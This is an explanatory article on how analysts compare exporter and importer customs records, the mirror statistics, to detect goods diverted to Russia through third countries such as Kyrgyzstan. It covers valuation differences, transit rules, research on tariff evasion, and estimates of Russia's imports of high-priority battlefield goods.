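# Mirror trade statistics and customs data for detecting sanctions circumvention

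## What customs records show and how they are compared

When goods cross a border, the country they leave usually records an export and the country they enter records an import. Mirror statistics are a partner country's record of a trade flow, which an analyst can use to check the other country's own record or to replace it where it is missing. Economists compared such records to study smuggling and tariff evasion long before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Since then, they have also used them to look for goods that Western companies are barred from selling to Russia but that reach it through other countries.

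Western governments first imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014 and added many more in 2022 and 2023. The sanctions coalition, meaning the countries that imposed export controls on Russia after February 2022, includes the EU, the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and several others. *Investigation into sanctions violations*, a study of the trade by the Norwegian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, reports that the export bans cover some 3,400 of about 15,000 groups of goods. The bans covered vehicles and some IT goods from March 2022, many tools, chemicals and mechanical parts from July, and more computer hardware and components from October. The Common High Priority list (CHP list) contains fifty product codes for the goods that the EU, the US, the UK and Japan consider most useful to Russia's weapons production.

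In April 2026 the Council of the European Union used trade figures to help justify banning exports of two products to Kyrgyzstan. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) covers machining centres for working metal and equipment that transmits voice and data, including network switches and routers. The Council cited figures for the first ten months of 2025, when Kyrgyz imports of CHP goods from the EU were almost 800% above their pre-war level and Kyrgyz exports of CHP goods to Russia were 1,200% above theirs. It also cited the failure of the Kyrgyz authorities to stop the trade after repeated requests. According to the European Commission's *Ensuring the implementation of sanctions*, this was the first use of a power that the EU had created in June 2023. The two percentages suggest that goods were passing through Kyrgyzstan to Russia, but they don't show how large the trade was to begin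 with or whether the machines that entered Kyrgyzstan were the same ones that left.

### One consignment from Frankfurt to Bishkek

Suppose that in October 2022 a wholesaler in Frankfurt sells a pallet of network switches to a company in Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital. A truck takes it through Poland, Lithuania and Latvia, then across Russia and Kazakhstan. The example is set in 2022 because the EU later closed this route to such cargo. A sanctions package that the Norwegian Helsinki Committee dates to March 2023 banned the transit through Russia of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). According to the trade-press report *11th EU sanction package targets circumvention attempts*, the next package extended the ban to more goods.

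Before the truck leaves, the wholesaler or its agent files an export declaration with German customs. The form has fields for the seller, the buyer, the goods, their product code, quantity and value, and the country of destination.

The product code, or HS code, comes from the Harmonized System, which numbers goods the same way worldwide up to six digits. Network switches fall under 8517 62. The first two digits stand for electrical machinery, the first four for telephones and other communications equipment, and the last two narrow this to machines that receive, convert and transmit voice, images or data. The EU adds two digits of its own, and other customs territories add theirs, so comparisons between countries usually have to stop at six. At that level, a cheap office switch and a router fit for a military field network have the same code.

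Exporting and importing countries usually measure the value of goods differently. Under the recommended definitions set out by UN Comtrade, the United Nations' database of official trade statistics, exporting countries should use an FOB-type value ("free on board"), which is the price of the goods plus the cost of bringing them to the exporting country's border. Importing countries should use a CIF-type value ("cost, insurance and freight"), which adds the cost of getting them from there to the importing country's border. If the switches are worth €200,000 at the German border, and freight and insurance for the rest of the trip cost €12,000, the correct German figure is €200,000 and the correct Kyrgyz figure is €212,000. This 6% difference between what the exporter records as sent and what the importer records as received is a mirror gap, and it arises here without any error or wrongdoing.

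Quantity, in pieces or kilograms, is a second measure of the same load, and freight costs do not affect it. Dividing value by quantity gives a unit value, which is a rough price.

The destination is the least reliable of these fields. The UN recommends entering the last country the goods will go to, as far as is known at the time of export, regardless of stops or resales on the way. The Frankfurt wholesaler enters Kyrgyzstan, and the German export record would be the same whether the switches were for a bank in Bishkek, the buyer had lied to hide a customer in Russia, or the wholesaler knew about that customer and was lying too.

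At the Russian border the carrier presents transit papers. These allow the truck to cross the territory without paying import duty, normally under customs seal, provided it reaches a named customs office at the other end. The pallet should therefore appear in neither Russian nor Kazakh import statistics. Trade statistics generally count goods that add to or subtract from a country's stock of material resources, and goods passing through under seal don't change that stock.

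In Bishkek, the importer or its broker files an import declaration with the CIF value and two country fields that are easy to confuse. The country of origin is where the goods come from under the rules of origin, which for a factory product usually means where it was made. The country of consignment is where the goods were dispatched from. If a factory in Shenzhen made the switches shipped from Germany, the country of origin is China and the country of consignment is Germany. Under UN Comtrade's guidance, countries should record imports by origin first, with consignment as a second partner, and exports by destination. A researcher who looks up Kyrgyz imports from Germany by origin will then find nothing, although Germany recorded €200,000 of exports to Kyrgyzstan.

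The choice between the two fields also changes what a study measures. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee sorts European goods in Russia by origin to judge how well manufacturers control where their products end up, and by place of departure to judge how well governments police their own borders. A country can do badly on the second measure because of goods made elsewhere. Lithuania's exports to Belarus, for example, rose far above normal after the invasion, but the Committee warns that the figure mixes Lithuanian products with those of other Western countries.

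Finally, statisticians in each country add up the month's declarations. The pallet counts towards German exports for October and, if the truck is slow, Kyrgyz imports for November. They publish the totals some weeks later, without identifying the seller, buyer or truck. Finnish Customs' *Exports to Russia decreased in April 2022 by 58 per cent* (2022), a typical monthly release, came out on 7 June. It put Finland's April exports to Russia at €144.3 million, with the largest fall, 83%, in machinery.

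### Transit, re-export and diversion

So far the pallet has done what its papers promised. Two other endings matter for sanctions.

In the first case, the Bishkek company clears the switches through customs, pays the duty, and sells them unchanged to a buyer in Novosibirsk. This is a re-export, in which foreign goods enter a country and leave it again without substantial change. Unlike goods in transit, the switches entered the Kyrgyz economy, at least on paper, so they should appear twice in Kyrgyz statistics, as an import and then as an export to Russia. Germany's record still lists Kyrgyzstan as the destination.

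In the second, the truck unloads somewhere in Russia and never reaches Bishkek, so no Kyrgyz import declaration is made. Analysts describe such goods as lost in transit because the German export to Kyrgyzstan has no matching Kyrgyz import. Both cases are forms of diversion, the movement of goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared or permitted. Re-export increases the intermediate country's recorded trade, while goods lost in transit are missing from its import records.

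Some legitimate stops also leave gaps in trade statistics. A country that uses the general trade system counts goods that enter its customs warehouses and free zones. A country that uses the strict version of the special trade system counts only goods that enter free circulation, meaning that the owner may dispose of them without customs restriction. If the wholesaler had sent the switches to a free zone in a country that uses the strict special system, and a trader there had shipped them on to Russia, that country's statistics would include neither movement.

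### Open borders inside the Eurasian Economic Union

Cargo can travel by road from Bishkek to Novosibirsk without a customs inspection. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan formed a customs union in 2010 and added free movement of goods, services, capital and labour in 2012. The economic study *Eurasian economic integration* describes how this became the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU) in 2015, when Armenia and Kyrgyzstan joined. Kyrgyzstan's accession ended customs control on its border with Kazakhstan, according to BRACE Law Firm's *Contracts Between Russian and Kyrgyz Companies*.

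Goods from outside therefore clear customs once, on entering the union's market, and can then go to any member. For trade between members, statisticians depend largely on reports from the trading firms, which are easier to skip than a declaration at a guarded border. This leaves large gaps in Russian data. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee found that Russian customs records omit Western goods arriving through Kazakhstan and Armenia, and much of what comes through Belarus.

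Traders were using this route well before the war to avoid duty and inspections. The Carnegie Endowment (2016), a US think tank, reported that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan imported $2.58 billion of Chinese clothing and footwear in the first half of 2016, according to Chinese customs figures. Russia, with six times their population, imported $2.73 billion. Carnegie thought most of the Central Asian imports were clearly for Russian customers, and the gap between the Chinese figures and the importing countries' own suggested that traders mostly paid no tariff on them. In 2022, a trader could use the same roads and gaps in customs records to move banned electronics.

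### National totals and shipment records

These forms produce two kinds of data. The public kind is national totals by product, which UN Comtrade collects from governments. Anyone can look up, for instance, Germany's exports of code 8517 62 to Kyrgyzstan in a given period. Comtrade does not include the names of buyers or sellers, shipment dates or ports, because official statistics treat company data as confidential. Its six-digit codes are also too coarse for some purposes, since the EU defines part of its bans at eight digits. Coverage is incomplete too. The World Bank noted that by March 2024 only 146 countries and areas had supplied annual goods data for 2022, compared with 177 for 2017.

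Totals that aren't broken down by product are also common. *Export of goods with the EAEU countries*, from the National Statistics Committee of the Kyrgyz Republic, shows Kyrgyz exports to Russia rising from $393.3 million in 2021 to $1,069.7 million in 2022, falling to $823.7 million in 2023, then rising to $1,151.7 million in 2024. Exports to Kazakhstan rose much less over the same years, from $382.2 million to $494.6 million, so something specific to trade with Russia changed in 2022. The table doesn't show whether the increase came from garments, fruit or network switches.

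A shipment record is the customs entry for one consignment. It often lists the seller, buyer, product description, brand, origin and value, which are most of the details missing from trade totals. Such records are available for few countries. According to the Norwegian Helsinki Committee, commercial suppliers sell them for Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan but not for Western countries, so researchers tend to see a sale from the buyer's side. The Committee found no customs data for Armenia. It considers the Russian and Kazakh import records probably of high quality because both states need them to collect duty. That reasoning is fair for declarations as importers file them, but it is less reassuring for later Russian files, which contain altered entries.

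The Committee's own study uses both national totals and customs records. With the totals, it takes a neighbour's imports from the West, subtracts the amount expected from earlier years, and treats the excess as probably bound for Russia. This covers every product but relies on an assumption about what normal trade would have been. The study also adds up the customs entries for selected goods, taking them at face value. That method doesn't require an assumption about normal trade, but it misses whatever importers did not declare.

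### Russia stops publishing

Russia classified its customs data in April 2022, so its imports could no longer be learned from its own statistics. The Moscow Times' *Russia Classifies Customs Data as Sanctions Expected to Bite* (2022) quotes the head of the Federal Customs Service, Vladimir Bulavin, calling the decision "a temporary measure" to avoid incorrect estimates, speculation and "discrepancies in imports". The latest figures available at the time were for January. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the service had classified only trade in military goods, aircraft and nuclear materials before the war, but the new restriction covered all trade, including trade within the EAEU.

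The Moscow Times' *Russia Resumes Publication of Trade Statistics After Year-Long Pause* (2023) reported that the Russian customs service would again release figures every month, 40 days after the period's end. In the same article, Janis Kluge, an economist at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, said he thought Russia had withheld the data to stop outsiders from watching the sanctions work in real time and perhaps refining them. The resumed releases gave only broad totals, without the country-by-country product tables that a mirror comparison requires.

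In October 2022, BOFIT's *Russian export earnings start to decline, recovery in imports continues* (2022), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, used the trading partners' records, which were still available, to estimate that Russia's goods imports in August were about 30% below their pre-invasion level. Imports from the EU had halved, while those from China had recovered fully and those from Turkey had doubled. Imports from Vietnam were down 60% even though Vietnam had imposed no sanctions, because demand in Russia had dropped and payments had become difficult. A fall in trade is therefore not a clean measure of the effect of export controls.

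BOFIT was asking how much Russia imports, which is the broadest question an analyst can put to these records. A second question is which third countries (those outside the coalition, other than Russia, through which goods may pass) saw their trade rise without an ordinary cause such as economic growth, inflation or the loss of another supplier. Answering it requires several years of earlier totals for comparison. To find out which exports never arrived, the analyst compares the exporter's figure for a product with the importer's, and must allow for freight, timing and origin before treating the remaining gap as suspicious. The last question, who sold to whom, can be answered only with shipment records. Even these might miss the Frankfurt pallet's resale from Bishkek to Novosibirsk, because no one has to file a customs declaration at the borders it crosses.

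## Why two countries record the same trade differently

Economists usually express the mirror gap as a difference of logarithms. For one product, one pair of countries and one period:

mirror gap = ln(recorded imports) − ln(recorded exports)

The gap is zero when the two records agree, positive when the importing country records more, and negative when it records less. For the Frankfurt pallet, recorded at €200,000 in Germany and €212,000 in Kyrgyzstan, the gap is ln(212/200), or about 0.06. A small log gap is close to the percentage difference, here 6%, but a large one can be far from it. If the importing country records half of what the exporting country does, the gap is −0.69, although the percentage difference is −50%.

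The formula depends only on the ratio of the two records, so an analyst can compare a trade worth thousands with one worth billions, and can subtract one year's gap from another's. But zero has no logarithm, so the formula gives no answer when goods are missing entirely from the importing country's record, and these may be the cases an investigator is looking for. Researchers avoid this problem by adding a small amount to both records, or by dividing the difference by the sum or average of the two. Some also put exports before imports in the formula, which reverses the sign.

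### Ordinary reasons for a gap

Official statisticians call these differences by the neutral word "asymmetries", as in the British government's guide *Reasons for trade in goods asymmetries*. UN Comtrade's *Guidelines on Analyzing and Reducing Bilateral Asymmetry* (2019) names differences in partner country, valuation and trade system as the three main statistical causes. Several smaller causes also contribute, not all pushing the gap in the same direction.

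Freight and insurance normally make imports look slightly larger than exports. Rodichev and Zinyakov (2026), in *Dynamics of Discrepancies in Russia's Foreign Trade Data*, note that Russia's central bank adjusts for them by 3.7% to 4.5%. The true figure depends on the route and the goods, since processors cost much less to ship relative to their price than cement does. Nitsch (2017), in *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries*, argues that applying one flat correction to every trade adds new distortions. Some countries, including Canada and Mexico according to UN Comtrade, compile their imports at FOB values, which already exclude international freight and insurance, so subtracting freight from their figures creates a false gap.

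Late arrival matters most when trade is changing quickly. Goods spend time in transit, and UN Comtrade notes that some also sit in customs warehouses for months. When trade is steady, late arrivals from the previous period offset the cargo that won't arrive until the next one. The gap turns negative when exports are rising, because imports lag behind them, and positive when exports are falling.

Recording a port country as the destination can produce much larger gaps. Cargo for a German buyer often lands at Rotterdam, so the exporting country may list the Netherlands as its destination while Germany records the import. Nitsch thinks this "Rotterdam effect" explains why Chile, Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire seem to overstate their exports to the Netherlands and understate those to Germany. The location of a company's headquarters can also distort the recorded destination. Zambia listed Switzerland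 as the destination of more than half its exports in 2008–2011 because the multinational mining firms had their headquarters there. Switzerland recorded imports from Zambia worth only about 1/6,000 of the exports Zambia reported, a log gap of about −8.7.

The exporter and the importer also choose product codes separately. If a German clerk files a device under one code and a Kyrgyz broker files it under a neighbouring code, there will be a negative gap in the first code and a positive gap in the second. Adding up trade values at the four-digit level removes both gaps if the two codes belong to the same heading. Revisions of the Harmonized System cause similar mismatches because countries adopt them at different times. One revision took effect in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

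Exchange rates can make the two records differ because countries record trade in their own currencies, while international databases publish it in dollars. If a currency falls sharply between the export and the import, or during a year for which statisticians use an average rate, the same invoice will have two dollar values.

Confidentiality rules can remove a trade from one country's figures. Where only one or two firms trade in a product, publishing the total would expose their business, so a statistical office may move the value to a residual category while its partner publishes the figure. Old reporting rules can have a similar effect. Nitsch notes that South Africa's trade statistics treated gold as if it were a country, which hid where the gold went. Many offices also leave out consignments below a minimum value or weight, so when a firm switches from pallets to small parcels, its trade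 can disappear from one country's statistics but not the other's.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe one product that a coalition country exports to one neighbour of Russia, in a year before sanctions and a year after.

| | Recorded exports | Recorded imports | Mirror gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sanctions | $100m | $104m | 0.04 |
| After sanctions | $100m | $60m | −0.51 |

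Before sanctions, the neighbour recorded $104m of imports for every $100m of exports, a difference that freight could easily account for. At that ratio it should have recorded $104m again, but it recorded only $60m, so $44m is missing. The log gap between imports and exports went from 0.04 to −0.51, a change of about −0.55, or ln(60/104). This corresponds to a shortfall of 42%, not 55%.

Freight can explain very little of this. If the neighbour had stopped including freight in import values, recorded imports would have fallen by $4m. Freight costs probably rise when carriers have to avoid a war, and that would make the missing sum larger.

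Late arrivals could explain more of the shortfall. Suppose exporters rushed out $20m of goods in the last weeks of the year to beat a new ban, and only $5m was in transit when the year began. Then $15m of the shortfall is cargo that has yet to arrive, and it should appear in the next year's imports. Suppose also that some buyers began collecting their goods from a warehouse in Istanbul, and that the neighbour now records $10m of them as imports from Turkey. An analyst can look for these goods in the neighbour's total imports of the product. With both corrections, imports rise to $85m and the shortfall drops to $19m, a log change of −0.20.

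A currency that lost a tenth of its value between the two records could explain up to another $10m of the gap. Differences in product codes could also explain some of it, but their effect is harder to judge. Importers may have declared goods under a neighbouring code because the product list was revised or because that code isn't under sanctions, and finding the goods under the other code doesn't show which. Any remaining gap may not be goods that went to Russia, since importers may have brought the goods into the neighbouring country and understated their value to save duty.

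The change in the gap is still better evidence than its size, because subtracting one year's gap from the other's removes anything that affects both years equally. In a list of trades ranked by size of gap, Zambia's exports to Switzerland would come near the top every year, although the gap has an ordinary explanation and might hardly change. The trade in the invented example would be far down the list, but its gap changed by 0.55 just when sanctions gave traders a reason to divert goods. The subtraction doesn't remove other causes that changed at the same time, and sanctions also lead lawful traders to use new ports, carriers and currencies. To separate those changes from evasion, the analyst needs to compare the trade with trade in other goods.

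### Chinese tariffs and missing imports

Economists had examined mismatched trade records since at least the 1960s, but for a long time they mostly treated the differences as measurement error. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2003) tested whether the gap was larger for goods on which importers had more to gain by cheating. They compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong in 1998, for 1,663 products at the six-digit classification level, and matched each product with its Chinese tax rate (tariff plus value-added tax).

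In the study of Hong Kong's exports to China, the gap measures exports relative to imports, so a larger gap means more missing imports. The gap grew by about 3% for each percentage point of tax (the estimate was 2.93). This implies that if one product's tax rate is ten points higher than another's, the share of Hong Kong's exports that appears in Chinese records is about a quarter lower for the higher-taxed product.

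For the average product, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded as direct exports to China, the opposite of what tax evasion would produce. Hong Kong also re-exported goods from other places, worth over five times as much as its direct exports, and Chinese customs officials seem to have counted some of these as Hong Kong goods. Fisman and Wei argued that this error did not matter for their estimate because the same tax applied to both kinds of goods, so officials had no reason to make the mistake more often for highly taxed products. The error would change the average gap without creating a link between the gap and the tax rate.

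Several further results make evasion the most convincing explanation. For products that China exempted entirely from import tariffs, the gap did not rise with the tax rate. Fisman and Wei also compared changes in tax rates between 1997 and 1998 with changes in the gap, and again found a positive but slightly weaker link. In 1996, tax rates within a single four-digit group of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least. China made the rates uniform in 1997, and the difference narrowed to about 3%.

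Fisman and Wei also found evidence of how importers evaded tax. For a given tax on a product, the gap was larger when similar products carried a lower tax, as one would expect if importers were declaring goods under lower-taxed codes. Such goods still appear in the importing country's statistics, and they can even create a surplus of recorded imports under the codes declared. In Nitsch's example, Madagascar's recorded imports of duty-free fertilisers, books and some cereals were well above what its partners recorded sending. An investigator who looks only for missing imports will overlook this kind of evasion.

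### Routes, prices and other ways to evade

Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2008), in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, used data for 29 exporting countries from 1996 to 2001 to calculate what share of each product's exports to China went through Hong Kong. China charged the same tariff on either route, so going through Hong Kong brought no legal tax saving. Yet the share rose by 0.29 percentage points for each percentage point of tariff. At an average tariff of 19%, this comes to about 5.5 percentage points out of an average share of 23%, so they attributed almost a quarter of the indirect trade to evasion.

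That figure is probably an upper estimate. When Fisman and colleagues looked only at changes in the tariff on the same product over time, which rules out fixed differences between products, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.17 points. By the same arithmetic, evasion would account for roughly 9% to 14% of the indirect trade. They still found the link among both standardised and specialised goods, but not among products that almost always entered China tariff-free. Most trade through Hong Kong therefore had some other purpose, although middlemen there did help importers evade tariffs.

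Misreporting is also easier when a good's price is hard to check. Beata Javorcik and Gaia Narciso studied German exports to ten Eastern European countries from 1992 to 2003 in *Differentiated Products and Evasion of Import Tariffs* (2008), which Rodichev and Zinyakov summarise. In eight of the ten countries, higher tariffs went with larger gaps between the two sides' records. The link was stronger for differentiated products, which have no standard market price, and importers mainly misstated prices rather than quantities. A customs officer can compare an invoice for copper with the price on a metals exchange, but has no such benchmark for a machine built to order.

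In later work on countries that joined the World Trade Organization, Javorcik and Narciso found that after accession, importers under-reported quantities more where tariffs were higher. They also found signs of increased misclassification. According to Rodichev and Zinyakov's summary, price manipulation had declined. An analyst who watched only prices would have seen evasion fall and missed that importers had partly switched to other methods.

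These studies concern taxes, whereas export controls forbid a sale outright, so research on other legal barriers gives a closer comparison. Rodichev and Zinyakov cite work by Hiau Looi Kee and Alessandro Nicita, who used 2018 data for 49 importing and 96 exporting countries. Kee and Nicita converted rules such as licensing requirements into an equivalent tariff. A 10% increase in this equivalent tariff was associated with a 15% increase in discrepancies, compared with 8% for a 10% increase in an actual tariff.

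Sanctions also change which record an analyst should doubt. Tariff evaders lie to customs in the importing country, so Fisman and Wei could treat Hong Kong's export figures as roughly true, but people who evade export controls lie to customs in the exporting country. Nitsch points out that traders can get round sanctions by misdeclaring a shipment's final destination, which inflates the exporting country's recorded trade with the destination they name. He describes a similar pattern in Fisman and Wei's later research on antiques and other cultural objects. Many countries forbid the export of these objects without permission, while the countries that buy them usually charge no duty and may seize goods that an importer has declared improperly. Dealers therefore have a reason to lie when they export the objects but declare them accurately on import. Fisman and Wei found that the gaps in this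 trade were closely correlated with corruption in the exporting countries.

### The objection to raw gaps

Other researchers have added up raw gaps to estimate how much money leaves poor countries illegally. Volker Nitsch, an economist at Darmstadt University of Technology, has repeatedly criticized this work. In *Trillion Dollar Estimate* (2016), he concluded that the estimate of about $1 trillion a year in illicit flows out of developing countries has no substantive meaning because it rests on arbitrary assumptions, mixed methods and skewed samples.

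His 2017 paper shows how much such estimates can differ. For 2010, one estimate of the outflow from Africa through false invoices was $40 billion, while another was $55 billion for sub-Saharan Africa alone. Two estimates for Turkey, covering different but overlapping periods, averaged $8.1 billion and $50 billion a year. For trade between China and the United States, he cites an analysis in which counting re-exports through Hong Kong cut the estimate of false invoicing by a factor of about four.

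National totals are part of the problem because they combine many transactions. If one importer overstates a value and another understates one by the same amount, the errors cancel and the total shows no discrepancy. If a trader declares one shipment under different product codes in the exporting and importing countries, an analyst who adds up the gaps can count it twice. Nitsch would prefer to match the export and import declarations for each transaction, but researchers rarely have access to both. Matching would still miss goods that nobody declared and false declarations that were the same in both countries.

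Maya Forstater makes the same point more mildly in *Illicit flows and trade misinvoicing* (2016). She writes that mirror statistics can be one source for a national study but are not clear evidence of false invoicing. Global Financial Integrity, a Washington think tank that produces many of these estimates, defended the approach in *Magnitudes versus Methodologies?*, replying that it had amended its method twice, once to include Hong Kong's data. It still uses mirror gaps in *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in the Western Hemisphere (2013–2022)* (2026), where it adjusts for freight, insurance and other known factors and calls the remainder a proxy for potential misinvoicing.

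Recorded exports can exceed recorded imports because many countries send their figures to UN Comtrade late or not at all. When an importing country is missing from the database, its suppliers' exports have no matching import records. This may be a simpler explanation for the gap that Ramli (2025) reported in *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data*. Ramli found that recorded world exports of aluminium products exceeded recorded imports from 2020 to 2024, and interpreted the difference as a coordinated effort to defeat monitoring. Late reporting would produce a gap that widens towards the most recent year.

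Comparing products partly answers Nitsch's objection. Freight, delays and clerical errors affect trade between Hong Kong and China, but there is no obvious reason they would make more imports go unrecorded as the tax rises. An analyst can likewise compare sanctioned goods with similar goods that remain legal. This comparison fails if an innocent cause affects the sanctioned goods more. For example, statisticians may withhold more figures on military equipment, or electronics may pass through hub ports more often than furniture does. The method also measures less than the trillion-dollar estimates are meant to. Fisman and Wei could estimate how much evasion rose with the tax rate, but not how much of the whole gap was evasion.

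### Russia's discrepancies before and after 2022

Rodichev and Zinyakov, of HSE University in Moscow, compared Russia's trade records with its partners' for 2003 to 2021, before there were sweeping sanctions to evade. They divided the trade into flows, each covering one partner, one of 97 broad product groups, and one direction. For each flow, they divided the absolute difference between the two records by their average. The resulting index is 0 when the records agree and 2 when only one country reports any trade.

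The average index was already around 0.7, roughly the value when one country records twice as much as the other. But this average gives a tiny flow of umbrellas the same weight as a huge flow of oil. When Rodichev and Zinyakov combined all partners and weighted product groups by value, the 2021 index was only 0.076 for Russia's exports and 0.11 for its imports. The import figure is equivalent to one record being about 12% larger than the other, and freight would account for perhaps a third of that difference. Before the invasion, the two sides' records were therefore fairly close for Russia's main goods but often very different for small and irregular trades.

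The unweighted index had been rising by about 0.004 a year on average, and faster after the first sanctions in 2014. It fell in crises such as those of 2008–2009 and 2020, perhaps because poorly documented trades stopped first. It then jumped in 2021, which makes that year a doubtful baseline for measuring the effect of the invasion. An earlier Russian study by Narbut and colleagues found that discrepancies shrank between 2012 and 2019. They compared Russia with its trading partners over a shorter period, and the results may also differ because the two studies weigh large and small trades differently.

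The evidence that sanctions caused the rise in discrepancies before 2022 is weak. Partners that imposed trade sanctions had slightly smaller discrepancies with Russia than those that did not, which Rodichev and Zinyakov attribute to stricter checks on trade with "unfriendly" countries. They suggest that evasion through third countries may explain why discrepancies grew elsewhere. But their sanctions variable records only whether a partner had imposed any trade sanctions, not which goods were covered, and time and sanctions together account for around 0.1% of the variation in the index. In one passage they treat the faster rise after 2014 as support for their hypothesis about sanctions, but they reject the hypothesis in their conclusion.

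The change in 2022 is much clearer. The value-weighted index for imports rose from 0.11 to 0.27, and a value of 0.27 is equivalent to one record being about 31% larger than the other. The increase extended to machinery, vehicles and food. The index for exports hardly moved, because the records for oil, metals and fertilisers still matched well and the main restrictions on Russian energy did not come until the end of the year. Using monthly totals up to 2024, Rodichev and Zinyakov dated the turning point to March 2022 for imports and March 2024 for exports.

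Their index doesn't show which record is larger, so the direction of the gap has to come from the totals. The Russian central bank's figure for imports was higher than the total exports to Russia that partners recorded, and the difference widened from about spring 2022. The bank had already removed freight costs, so they can't explain the difference. Some partners may not have published figures, and the bank's estimates may be wrong. But the difference would also arise if suppliers recorded goods as exports to other countries, whether a trader there resold them or they got lost in transit. If so, an analyst who substitutes partners' exports to Russia for the missing Russian data will underestimate Russia's imports.

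## Reading Russia's imports and sudden trade spikes from partners' export totals

Russia publishes so little trade data that analysts still estimate its imports from its partners' exports, even though the result is probably too low. BOFIT (2026) puts Russia's goods imports at $161 billion in the first half of 2026, 14% more than a year earlier. Russian customs figures show that machinery, equipment and vehicles made up about half of these imports. This category is broad enough to include both combine harvesters and machine tools for an arms factory.

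### Adding up what partners report

To recover the missing detail, an analyst adds up the exports to Russia that each partner country recorded for a given product code and month. The total depends on which countries the analyst includes and how they handle countries that haven't reported.

The *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, covers the 27 EU members and eleven other countries, including China, Turkey, India and Kazakhstan, which together accounted for 80% of Russia's trade in 2019. The combined total ends at the last month for which all 38 countries have reported. In February 2026 it ended at November 2025, although China, Japan and Turkey had published their December figures. Bruegel was still updating the tracker in November 2026, and other economists use its data. *Russia is shifting its foreign trade massively towards China* (Astrov, 2025) uses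 the Russian central bank's figures for total trade and Bruegel's for individual countries. Subtracting trade with those countries from the total leaves trade with countries outside the tracker, plus any goods that partners recorded as going elsewhere.

In BOFIT's *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*, Simola (2023) added up 86 countries' exports to Russia at the six-digit level and compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2021. Simola had to merge or drop some product codes because the Harmonized System changed in 2022, and had no data for Belarus or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). For all goods together, the partners' sum had a 98% correlation with the Russian central bank's monthly figures before the invasion and 96% after it. This supports using the sum to judge the direction of change, but one series could still be well below the other.

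The KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks a much narrower set of goods, the fifty codes on the CHP list. For the first quarterly *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, published in April 2026, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) used the exports to Russia that countries reported to UN Comtrade. China had not yet submitted its 2025 figures, so they took those from Chinese customs, whose numbers differ from China's later Comtrade submissions by far less than 1%. They left out November and December because the Chinese data looked incomplete.

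Risinger and colleagues calculate that the countries in their data have supplied about 97–98% of all Russia's imports since at least 2010. Their coverage of CHP goods is probably lower, because the UAE, which publishes no product-level trade statistics, supplied about 5% of Russia's CHP imports in 2023, according to an earlier KSE investigation. Some countries' figures also stop early. Kazakhstan's end in February 2024, and Thailand's end in February 2025, when its CHP exports to Russia reached $32 million, their highest monthly total on record. Entering zero for the missing months would make Thailand's exports appear to stop right after their peak.

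### How far imports of CHP goods fell

The first two trackers of 2026, which measure what partners reported, found that the value of Russia's imports of CHP goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period, and that about 75% of these imports now came from China. The October 2026 edition, which KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) summarises, casts doubt on this fall. It adds records of individual import transactions and suggests that imports in 2023 may have matched or exceeded their pre-war level. Partners may therefore have reported far less than what arrived.

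The coalition had provided more than half of Russia's CHP imports before the war, but in those reported figures its direct exports almost disappeared. Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland cut their exports steeply at once, while South Korea and Taiwan kept selling meaningful amounts until early 2023. China's share had been about 25–30%, and Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) put it at 75–85% in the second tracker, from July 2026.

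China's share of Russia's imports can rise without China replacing the lost goods. For parts of transmission, radar and display equipment (code 8529 90), its share rose from 39% before the war to 81% in 2025, yet the value of China's exports of these parts to Russia fell by more than half, which implies that Russia's total reported imports under the code fell by more than three quarters. By contrast, Chinese suppliers had taken over nearly all the coalition's former trade in static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, by 2023.

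The results also vary with the type of good. The *Common High Priority List* from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts the fifty codes into four tiers, and the KSE trackers use the A and B subdivisions of the third and fourth.

- Tier 1 consists of integrated circuits, for which the Netherlands had been Russia's main supplier. Hong Kong took its place, but with monthly sales that hardly matched what the Dutch alone had sent.
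- Tier 3.B includes bearings and optical components. Risinger and colleagues think that Russia's imports of these probably fell little, once one allows for the missing reports from Kazakhstan and Thailand.
- Tier 4.B, computer-controlled machine tools and their components, is the only tier in which Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Russia had increased its imports.

A Tier 1 baseline that treats the months just before the invasion as normal makes the later fall in imports look larger than it was. Dutch sales to Russia ran at about $20 million a month in 2021, then jumped to $63 million in December, apparently because Russian buyers were stockpiling before the invasion. Russian factories could draw on those stocks while recorded imports were low.

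Trade values are also an imperfect guide to how many goods Russia obtained, because prices rose. BOFIT found that the prices of controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, as reported by The Moscow Times (2025). Risinger and Hilgenstock found that quantities also fell sharply after the controls began, but only about 76% of the trade by value has records of the number of items. Weight is available for about 97%, but a crate of bearings adds more to a total by weight than a box of processors does. It is therefore clearer that volumes fell than by how much.

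Simola's earlier results are consistent with this. The value of Russia's reported imports of "high-priority battlefield items", which she took from the July 2023 version of the CHP list, was about 40% lower in the first half of 2023 than two years before. Imports of other dual-use goods were 30% lower. Imports of other sanctioned technology had recovered fully, and so had Russia's total imports, according to the central bank's figures. Missing records are therefore a better explanation for the fall in battlefield goods than weak demand, since a country at war needs more of these goods. Simola also noted that Russian customs data showed much higher imports of semiconductors than partners' export data did.

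### Measuring a spike

Total exports to Russia omit goods that suppliers declared for other countries. To look for those goods, an analyst examines a supplier's exports to third countries and estimates how much of any increase is abnormal, meaning above the level predicted from earlier trade and exports to the rest of the world.

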